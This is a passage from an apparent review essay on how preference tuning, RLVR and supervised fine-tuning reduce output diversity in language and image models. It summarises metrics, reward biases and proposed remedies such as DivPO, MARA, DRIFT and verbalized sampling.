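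*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports such a crossover for RLVR. Across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, the trained models did better at small k and their base models at large k. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning the trained models used, so the paper concludes that RLVR made existing solutions more likely and did not add new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ones.

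The crossover can lie well beyond the number of attempts that people make in practice. Karouzos and colleagues' figures for 1 and 16 attempts, in per cent, are:

| Test | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 24 → 54 | 38 → 53 | 44 → 58 |
| Algebra | 50 → 76 | 71 → 81 | 77 → 79 |
| Geometry | 21 → 50 | 43 → 63 | 51 → 60 |

With sixteen attempts, the base model matches Instruct on MBPP but still trails it on algebra and geometry. Instruct trails Think on both mathematics tests on the first attempt but overtakes it by the sixteenth.

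Pass@k is an indirect measure of diversity. It counts an answer as correct however the model reached it, so a model given hundreds of attempts can guess a short numerical answer by luck. It also doesn't measure how many correct methods a model knows, since one is enough to pass. And most of this evidence concerns RLVR, not preference fine-tuning.

Supervised training can cause the same trade-off before any reinforcement learning begins. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k deteriorates quickly during SFT on reasoning tasks while pass@1 improves, and that later reinforcement learning does not restore it. That seems to conflict with the finding that distillation extends a model's reach, because distillation is a form of SFT. The amount of training may reconcile them. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints with too little, moderate and excessive supervised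 training on a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Supervised training | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Excessive | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Moderate training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Further training added almost nothing to pass@1 and lowered pass@k by 3.5 points. Token entropy fell throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed that pass@k rose and then fell.

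*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) extends the question of dosage to RLVR, attributing the loss to training for too long. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the limits of its base model when the training follows a curriculum. If that is right, the crossover results from how developers have usually run RLVR and is not inherent to the method.

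## Locating the loss in image models

Researchers can track diversity in language models through several training stages, but those who study image models usually take a public model, train it further on one reward, and compare its images before and after. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward stage but does not show what variety earlier training had already removed. The kind of variety lost depends partly on the reward, because each reward gives higher scores to a particular look.

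### What the rewards favour

Most preference rewards build on CLIP, a pair of encoders that give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's judgments of images. HPS scores an image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different vision-language encoder. Aesthetic predictors put a small network on top of CLIP's image features and ignore the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject can score well.

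Other rewards check whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used an object detector to reward correct counts:

r = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

An image with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. For signs with a given wording, a text-recognition model reads the text in the image. The number of single-character corrections that text needs is divided by the length of the intended wording, and the reward is 1 minus the result, with a minimum of 0. Two wrong letters out of ten score 0.8.

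Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro-1B on several rewards and inspected the results. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Training on an object detector, or on a model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. A counting reward doesn't explicitly favour plain scenes, but objects are probably easier to detect in them.

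Chen and colleagues found a similar bias in HPS, which gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered image made for a prompt about minimalism. HPS scored a glossy image lower when they added "realistic" to the scoring prompt. If gloss earns extra reward whatever the prompt, training will push every image towards it.

### What image diversity scores detect

The usual diversity scores average a distance over pairs of images. LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes at corresponding positions in two images. DreamSim compares features from a model trained to match people's judgments of visual similarity. Researchers can also use the cosine distance between features from a general encoder, such as DINO, or count specific attributes.

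| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Differences in shape and texture at the same position | A repeated subject that has moved or has a new background |
| DreamSim | Differences in overall appearance | A repeated detail, such as a face, in otherwise different scenes |
| Cosine distance between features | Whatever the encoder represents | Whatever the encoder ignores |
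| Attribute counts | The listed attributes | Everything else |

Suppose a face fills a tenth of each portrait and every part of the image contributes equally to the distance. If the model starts to draw the same face every time but keeps varying everything else, the average distance falls by only about 10%, even though a viewer would easily notice the repetition. A face-recognition encoder would also detect the repeated face, but not if every portrait had the same lighting instead.

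Scores for identity and structural variety can also move in opposite directions. In *DivRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place a given subject, such as a particular dog, in new scenes. When they rewarded only the subject's identity, their identity score rose from 0.61 to 0.69, but a score for how far the subject's structure departed from the original picture fell from 0.43 to 0.38. The model preserved the subject partly by copying its pose. A single similarity score would not separate this unwanted copying from the likeness that users want.

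### From DDPO to Flow-GRPO

DDPO and DRaFT, two methods from 2023, set the pattern for later work. DDPO uses a policy gradient, while DRaFT uses the gradient of the reward itself. According to Hong and colleagues, DRaFT's developers had already reported visual patterns specific to each reward and some loss of diversity.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they trained on an aesthetic score, DRaFT and a similar gradient method, ReFL, reached high rewards, but the images became much less diverse and matched their prompts much less closely. DDPO lost diversity quickly without reaching comparable rewards.

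A high reward does not always require losing that much diversity. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how often each method could query the aesthetic score. An existing gradient method reached a score of 7.80 with a mean DreamSim distance of 0.24, while their own method reached 7.87 with a distance of 0.53. Both used a KL penalty, so the difference came from how they trained the model.

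Flow-GRPO is the basis of most of the later studies. It adds the randomness that GRPO needs to a flow model's steps without changing the distribution of images at any step. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three kinds of reward, with and without a KL penalty. They also scored image quality with DeQA, an automatic rater that gave the untuned model 4.07:

| Reward | Task score before | Task score without KL → with KL | Quality without KL → with KL |
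|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts, colours and positions | 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 2.77 → 4.01 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 3.66 → 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 → 23.31 | 4.16 → 4.22 |

Without the penalty, training on counts or text damaged image quality. Training on PickScore did not, but the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. A quality score would not have detected this. Liu and colleagues did not compute a diversity score, so the evidence for the convergence is a set of example images. The penalty prevented the convergence with little loss of reward, although training took longer.

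Later researchers have dropped the penalty because it slows training. The experiments in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025), for example, mostly omit it for this reason. Some of the strongest published cases of narrowing therefore come from models trained with no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model, and they may overstate how much diversity a carefully regularised model would lose. The form of the penalty also matters. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared several divergences and found that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, best balanced alignment and diversity.

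### DiverseGRPO and the early denoising steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, used Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty as their baseline. They trained two base models, with PickScore or a later version of HPS as the reward, for more than 720 steps. Their plots show diversity falling during training, but their table of results covers only the trained models, so it does not give the loss from the untuned starting point. It compares the baseline with their own method:

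| Base model and reward | DreamSim distance, Flow-GRPO → DiverseGRPO | FID from untuned images, Flow-GRPO → DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 → 0.152 | 56.2 → 43.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 → 0.158 | 68.7 → 62.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 → 0.185 | 34.0 → 29.8 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) here compares the trained model's images with the untuned model's. It rises when images become more alike, but also when they all change style or improve, so it does not measure diversity alone.

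DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for unusual images. It groups the images made for one prompt by their DreamSim distances and gives each image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in that image's group. If 15 of 16 images look alike, the odd one gets a bonus about four times what each of the others gets. Because the bonus uses DreamSim, the gain in DreamSim distance is not an independent test. The lower FID, which came without a drop in quality scores, is better evidence that the trained model stayed closer to its original range.

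Liu, Huang and colleagues also measured which denoising steps contribute most to diversity. They generated images that shared their path up to a given step and then diverged. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. These steps set the overall composition, and later ones mostly refine it.

The usual KL penalty is weakest in the early denoising steps. At each step, it equals the squared shift in the predicted mean divided by twice the variance of the added noise. Early steps add more noise, and doubling the noise's standard deviation cuts the penalty for the same shift to a quarter. DiverseGRPO removes the division by the variance and applies the penalty only to the early steps.

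Kang and colleagues gave the reward less influence over early steps for a different reason. They consider each early step unimportant to the finished image and hard to score accurately. When they removed this discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost diversity and matched its prompts less well. The two studies differ on how much early steps matter, but both results suggest that strong reward-driven changes to those steps have drawbacks.

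### Preference mode collapse and DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues, whose study appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, call the convergence of preference-tuned models on a few high-scoring kinds of image "preference mode collapse". Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for faces, art styles, layouts and tones. It uses a separate measure for each:

- **Faces:** the mean cosine similarity between face-recognition vectors, where lower means more varied.
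- **Styles:** the estimated number of real paintings that the generated images would match most closely if the model made unlimited images, divided by the same estimate for a reference set of real paintings.
- **Layouts:** 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images of the same prompt.
- **Tones:** the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

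They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS for 300 steps with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to images. In another experiment, they added CLIP's score for how well the image matches the prompt to the reward. GenEval, in the last row, automatically tests whether images show the requested objects, colours and positions.

| | Untuned | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO, HPS + CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
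| Face similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Tone variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.316 |
| HPS | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

Both methods made the images less varied on every measure, and Flow-GRPO removed about three-quarters of the style coverage. Chen and colleagues also showed 20 people sets of images from five models and asked which model's images best reflected the requested variety without repetition. For tone, they chose the untuned model 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO model 7.7% of the time.

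The study's remedy, D²-Align, learns a correction to the prompt's vector inside the reward model and then trains the image model on the corrected reward. It scored better than untuned FLUX on all four diversity measures and raised HPS to 0.343. However, it trained the image model for only 20 steps, after learning the correction for 3,000 steps, so comparing it with the 300-step runs does not isolate the effect of the correction.

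The layout score is the benchmark's only measure of diversity among images generated from the same prompt. But counting mistakes also raise the score. If a prompt asks for two boats and the model draws two in one image and four in another, the overlap cannot exceed one half, even if both boats from the first image appear in exactly the same places in the second.

### Convergence, artefacts and ignored prompts

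Most DivGenBench prompts name the attribute they test, as in "a painting in the style of Rococo". A model that ignores the word "Rococo" loses style coverage because it fails to follow the prompt. It might still vary its style when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The results with the CLIP reward suggest that much of the diversity loss comes from models ignoring their prompts. Adding this reward, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, to Flow-GRPO restored most of the lost GenEval score and roughly two-thirds of the lost variety in style, layout and tone. Faces became slightly more varied than before tuning. HPS also rose less in that run, so weaker optimisation of HPS may account for some of the recovery. Adding the CLIP reward to DanceGRPO improved three of the diversity measures, but style coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108.

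Artefacts are a separate problem. Hong and colleagues found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, and such errors appeared under every reward they tried. To find out why training did not remove them, they assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image had an artefact and the other did not:

| Reward model | Preferred the sound image | Tied | Preferred the flawed image |
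|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. Despite the artefacts, training did not necessarily make the images worse overall. On a separate benchmark, the model trained on HPS scored 0.45 for realism, compared with 0.36 for the untuned model.

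Artefacts can also distort a diversity score in either direction. Limbs deformed differently in each image increase the distances between images, while a flaw shared by all of them reduces the distances. By contrast, when a model converges on one good image, quality scores hold steady while images from different seeds become nearly the same. Flow-GRPO showed this pattern in training on PickScore without a KL penalty.

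A study can separate these effects with two sets of prompts. The first set leaves an attribute open, as in "a portrait of a baker", and the researcher generates several images from each prompt to measure the model's default variety. The second set specifies the attribute to test whether the model can still produce it. The researcher can also check both sets of images for artefacts and score the images without them separately.

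### Variety in the people depicted

Sixteen portraits of engineers could differ in pose, clothing, lighting and background, and score high on LPIPS and DreamSim, even if nearly all the engineers appeared to be white. Detecting this requires counting the people's apparent attributes.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, counted people by perceived race and gender in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations and used automatic classifiers to label each person. They did not compute LPIPS or DreamSim distances, so the contrast between demographic and general diversity is an argument rather than a measured result.

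Their Fairness Score compares the share p of each of D categories with an even split:

F = 1 − Σ|p − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

It is 1 when all the categories are equally common and 0 when every image falls into one. With FairFace, a classifier of faces, the shares were:

| Perceived race | Untuned model | After their training |
|---|---|---|
| White | 57% | 27% |
| Latino | 24% | 31% |
| Asian (East and Southeast) | 10% | 19% |
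| Indian (South Asian) | 6% | 14% |
| Black | 3% | 8% |
| Fairness Score | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The untuned model scored 0.82 for gender with the same classifier and 0.99 with the other two classifiers, so someone who measured only gender would have found little wrong.

The training method, multi-axis max@K, scores a set of images together. It takes the highest classifier score in the set for each category, then adds up these maxima. An image gets credit only when it scores higher in some category than the other images in the set. Adding the category scores within each image first would give every image the same total, because each image's scores sum to 1.

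Pooling the occupations partly hides how limited the range of people is within each one. If the 16 images for each occupation were random draws from the pooled shares in the table, they would include on average about 3.8 of the five labels before training and 4.6 after it. The actual averages were 3.3 and 3.7. The trained model therefore still tends to draw a limited range of people for a given occupation, and part of the pooled balance comes from differences between occupations.

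The score also depends on the prompt's wording. For the same occupations, the untuned model scored 0.33 with "a professional headshot of" and 0.56 with "a candid photo of", followed by the occupation and "at work". The labels are uncertain too. All three classifiers agreed on only 14% to 26% of the images that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. The five categories also leave out many people.

The experiment does not show whether preference fine-tuning narrows representation, because the reward came from the category labels and the comparison started from a model that already had the skew. Running the same count before and after training on PickScore or HPS would answer that question.

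### Comparing images with text

Mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score, recall and coverage work for images as well as text, with a different encoder. Counting attributes in images is like labelling ideas in text, and researchers can convert either into an effective number. Token entropy has no useful counterpart in flow models with a fixed noise schedule, because the entropy of each step stays constant.

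Percentage changes are not comparable between metrics, and they can differ widely even for the same images. When Liu, Huang and colleagues compared their method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore, their method scored 19% higher on DreamSim distance and 184% higher on BeyondFID, another comparison with the untuned model's images. The percentage also depends on whether a metric reports similarity or distance. In the preference mode collapse study, Flow-GRPO raised the similarity of faces by 40%, which is equivalent to a 15% fall in cosine distance.

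Even the same measure gives different levels of diversity in different studies. Kang and colleagues found that the gradient method lost much of its diversity, but its DreamSim distance was still 0.24, well above the 0.15 of the more diverse model in the DiverseGRPO study. The two studies used different base models, prompts and rewards.

The 62% fall in embedding distance for Olmo 3 Think therefore cannot show that text models lose more diversity than image models. A fairer comparison would place each loss between two reference points from its own medium. For text, these are rewordings of one idea and a set of distinct ideas. For images, they could be small changes to one composition and several different compositions that all fit the prompt. Even then, someone would have to decide which differences between pictures matter as much as a difference between ideas.

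## Testing whether a remedy restores diversity

Researchers have proposed many ways to recover lost variety, both during and after training. Almost any method can raise a diversity score if quality falls, since even random text scores well. A good test therefore compares methods at equal quality, uses a diversity measure not used in training, and checks the result against human judgments or labels of what the outputs contain.

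### Comparing methods at equal quality

Suppose a prompt has three acceptable answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The first two rows below follow from the formula for the RLHF optimum. The last row is for a hypothetical new method.

| Training | Shares of the three answers | Average reward | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.05 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.985 | 1.55 |
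| Standard, β = 0.1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.958 | 2.30 |
| New method | 70%, 10%, 20% | 0.950 | 2.23 |

Compared with the first row, the new method raises diversity by more than 40% and lowers reward by less than 4%. But a developer could get higher diversity and reward than the new method by doubling the baseline's β. A fair comparison varies the baseline's ordinary settings, such as β and temperature, and plots quality against diversity for both methods. The new method is an improvement only where its curve lies above the baseline's.

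A second reward model or human ratings are a safer measure of quality than the reward used in training.

### Choosing rare good answers as the preferred ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which responses DPO pairs for training. The method samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then pairs the rarest response from a group near the top with the most common response from a group near the bottom, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A setting called ρ fixes the width of the groups. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%, the top group is everything above 0.7 and the bottom group everything below 0.3. Rarity can be measured by probability under the model, by word frequency or by a language model used as a judge.

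In one task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. Those two figures alone would be weak evidence that DivPO improves on DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the starting model's temperature, and DivPO was at least as diverse as every baseline at the same reward.

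The advantage shrank when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned each model's keywords into a full paragraph:

| Source of the keywords | Reward | Unique words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.1609 | 765.6 |
| DPO | 0.1638 | 708.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 0.1638 | 709.4 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 0.1625 | 736.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 0.1600 | 814.4 |

At the same reward as DPO, DivPO produced 0.2% more unique words. It did somewhat better near the starting model's reward, where it produced 6% more unique words than that model and its reward was 0.6% lower. The same Llama model wrote all the stories, which probably made the differences smaller.

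DivPO's best result is on the persona prompt, which made Llama repeat "Astrid". When fresh answers were sampled during training, the number of unique names, cities and occupations averaged 54% of the number of valid answers, compared with 8.5% for DPO trained the same way. The rewards were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. The reported gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. This version of DivPO chose its training pairs by word frequency, which is close to what the test counted. A version that used the model's probabilities still reached 46%, though its reward was lower, at 0.134.

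### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, α for the entropy and β for the log-probability under the reference model. For two answers, the optimal probability of each is proportional to

p₀^(β/α) · s^(1/α)

where s is the share of raters who prefer it. Setting α equal to β gives back the standard objective. In the earlier 60/40 example with β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority answer's share from 98% to 88%, and at α = 1 it is 60%.

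The result is the standard optimum with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature is applied to one token at a time, which can change the ranking of responses. Suppose response A's first token has a probability of 0.45 and the rest of the response is certain, while response B's first token has a probability of 0.55 and its second has 0.9, with the rest certain. B is then more likely overall, at about 0.50 to A's 0.45. At a token temperature of 2, A becomes more likely, at 0.47 to B's 0.39. A temperature applied to whole responses always keeps B ahead.

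A large α also weakens the reference model's suppression of nonsense. At α/β = 10, a response that was a million times less probable than another under the reference model becomes only about four times less probable, before accounting for the reward. Quality fell at high settings in the experiments, although Slocum and colleagues report that the outputs never became mostly nonsensical.

Researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with soft preference learning and with DPO, both at β = 0.1, and plotted full curves for three quality measures against three diversity measures. Soft preference learning beat DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method they tried, including top-p and min-p, in six. This is a stronger test than most because none of the diversity measures was part of the training objective. But it lacks human ratings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied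 two of the diversity measures and one of the quality measures. The main comparison also kept β fixed, so DPO with a larger β might do as well.

The extra variety helped on difficult mathematics. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, soft preference learning beat plain DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. A developer who expects one attempt per problem would have little reason to switch from DPO.

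### Raising the reward of rare answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the reward so that the optimum itself is varied. Training first picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. Every answer y whose reward reaches a chosen threshold then gets a new reward:

R′(y) = R(z) + β · (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. Substituting R′ into the formula for the optimum cancels p₀(y), so all the good answers have the same target probability. If the anchor is nine times as probable as another good answer and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22.

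The threshold matters a great deal because MARA ignores differences in reward above it, so a barely acceptable answer gets the same target probability as the best one. MARA also equalises probability across responses rather than ideas, so a metaphor with a hundred acceptable wordings gets a hundred times the probability of a metaphor with only one.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. They then added MARA to the same algorithm:

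| | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA and RLOO are close in quality here. MARA's training reward is about 1% lower than RLOO's, but the second reward model, which was not used in training, scored MARA higher. The gain in distinct answers is less certain. Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL gain of 0.26 could easily be noise. The forward-KL gain of 0.74 is about twice its standard error if the two counts are independent. Embedding diversity did not recover at all.

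A test on drug design gave a similar split. With the same number of reward evaluations, MARA found 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method at the looser of two score thresholds (6,834 against 6,569). But the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59 with MARA, a change roughly the size of its variation between runs. Extra molecules are less useful to a chemist if they are small variations on the same structures.

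### DRIFT and GARDO for images

DRIFT, introduced in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, makes three changes to GRPO for image models. It generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which tends to leave out images with extreme rewards. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also gives each image a capped bonus for its DreamSim distance from the others in its group.

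He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, observe that a KL penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. They compare each image's rank on the training reward with its rank on two other reward models, and penalise only the roughly 10% of images where the training reward looks most inflated. They periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty does not hold back later progress. They also give extra weight to images that are both good and unusual. In a toy problem with several high-reward clusters, ordinary training either failed to raise the reward or collapsed, depending on β, while GARDO found every cluster.

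*Beyond the Dirac Delta* compares both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | Reward | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 43.7 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 42.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 44.9 |

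DRIFT trained on DreamSim distance, and by that measure it restored about half of the diversity that GRPO had removed. By CLIP distance and the Vendi score, which it did not train on, it restored about a fifth. DRIFT's Vendi score is only slightly higher than that of GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, although its reward is far higher. In a different experiment on FLUX.dev, perceptual entropy restored nearly three-quarters of the lost Vendi score.

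The paper reports diversity gains of 4% to 81% "at matched alignment", but these are DRIFT's average percentage leads over the other trained models, whose rewards were lower. The comparison probably understates DRIFT's advantage, since the other models would normally lose more diversity in reaching a reward of 0.92.

The size of the reward gap is odd, because plain GRPO optimises the reward alone and still reached only 0.59. DRIFT may explore better, but it also generates twice as many images, and the baselines may have needed longer training. Comparing all the methods with equal compute would help to separate these explanations.

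The diversity bonus changes which images score best, because over a whole path from noise to image it adds up to a reward for the diversity of the finished image. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* argues that the bonus leaves the best possible policy unchanged, but if that were true, the bonus could not restore variety that the original optimum lacks.

GARDO's diversity benefit depended on the model and reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GARDO had a higher Vendi score than GRPO when trained on PickScore (43.1 versus 36.2), but a lower one when trained on the Human Preference Score (31.7 versus 33.8). It achieved a higher reward than GRPO in both cases.

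### Temperature and verbalized sampling

Users who cannot retrain a finished model can still change how they sample from it and what they ask. Raising the temperature is the simplest option, but it often damages the text before it adds many ideas. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, both examples at the normal temperature featured a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the two examples had a new doctor, but the other still featured Amelia and broke down into fragments of code.

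In verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. For example, a prompt might say "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by a request for a joke about coffee. They reason that a narrowed model returns its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives a spread of jokes when asked for a distribution, because a spread is the most typical response to that request. Users can seek more diversity by asking only for answers below a given probability.

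In creative writing, verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It brought diversity to 66.8% of the base model's level. Zhang and colleagues also report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and larger benefits for more capable models. They held the total number of answers constant, so a method that gives five answers per call used a fifth as many calls as one that gives a single answer.

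Part of the gain over direct prompting comes from asking for a list, because the model has the earlier answers in its context and can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested lists without probabilities, which are the right baseline for judging what the probabilities add.

A list can also hide repetition between calls. Suppose six calls each return the same five jokes. The pool of thirty answers has an effective number of 5, compared with 1 for a model that tells one joke thirty times, but every user gets the same five jokes. Comparing answers from separate calls would reveal the repetition.

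*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's product ideas became much less diverse when each came from a separate session, where the model could not see its earlier answers. Having the model draft short ideas and then revise them to be more different increased diversity. The researchers were surprised that an agent told to make ideas bolder greatly reduced diversity. Prompts that sound helpful therefore still need testing.

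### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether small changes to the wording of a prompt are enough to restore diversity. Using the 15 models and 12 topics from their metaphor experiment, they compared the plain request with five rewordings. They added the word "creative", asked for originality without clichés, suggested drawing on an unexpected domain, cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to work out what most language models would write and do something else.

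All five rewordings raised the embedding measures of diversity, both within each model and in the pooled answers. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank (the Vendi calculation applied after subtracting the average embedding) from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 in the pool. It also produced shorter answers, so the increase is not due to length. However, the models did not clearly become more different from one another. Measured by mean distance, their average answers became slightly more alike under four of the five rewordings.

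To see whether the answers contained new ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in 100 answers per topic for three of the prompts, and repeated this with a second sample:

| | Plain prompt | Poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Most common idea, as a share of classified answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |

The number of ideas did not rise significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.39), but the most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers. The labelling method may have missed new ideas, because it counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and those answers could contain many rare new metaphors or just be odd. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so the experiment cannot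 show that the rewordings improve diversity at equal quality.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a similar result using labels. Asking frontier models for variety cut the embedding similarity of their teaching materials by 28% and the overlap of their wording by 34%, but the mix of instructional forms, such as the types of revision suggested for an essay, hardly changed.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that combining two prompts for diversity adds overhead without making outputs more diverse if both address the same cause of convergence, while prompts that address different causes may reinforce each other.

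### Can the loss be repaired after training?

Researchers disagree about whether these prompts are enough. Jiang and colleagues originally called for training-level solutions because min-p sampling had failed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other methods, and that min-p was a poor choice. They reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's own developers and found no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling.

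Karouzos and colleagues also favour changing the training. They found that suppressing Olmo 3 Think's visible reasoning did not restore diversity on most tasks. This is compatible with the results for verbalized sampling, because they did not prompt the model for variety. A model can give a narrow range of answers by default, with or without reasoning, and still produce many of the missing ones on request.

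Prompts also don't help people who don't know to use them, though a provider could build them into its product. They can only elicit answers that the model still has some realistic chance of producing. In the image experiments, adding noise to the prompt embedding during training preserved variety, but adding it only when generating images made no noticeable difference.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a direct test for text. A researcher could ask the base, SFT and DPO models for varied answers, using whichever prompt works best for each, and count the distinct acceptable ideas in the same number of answers from each model. If the DPO model matched the base model, prompting could restore the lost diversity. If it still produced fewer ideas after a thorough search for better prompts, that would be good evidence that training had made some answers impractical to obtain by prompting.

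## Measuring which views the model still expresses

To find out whether a model serves people who disagree, researchers have to label the views in its answers and test whether it can express each view on request. Diversity scores don't measure this. If a model writes sixteen essays on whether a town should ban cars from its centre, and all of them favour the ban for different reasons, they could score well on most measures of diversity but be useless to a resident who opposes the ban. A model that gives the same balanced answer sixteen times would help both sides but score zero for within-prompt diversity.

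### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent differing values and perspectives.

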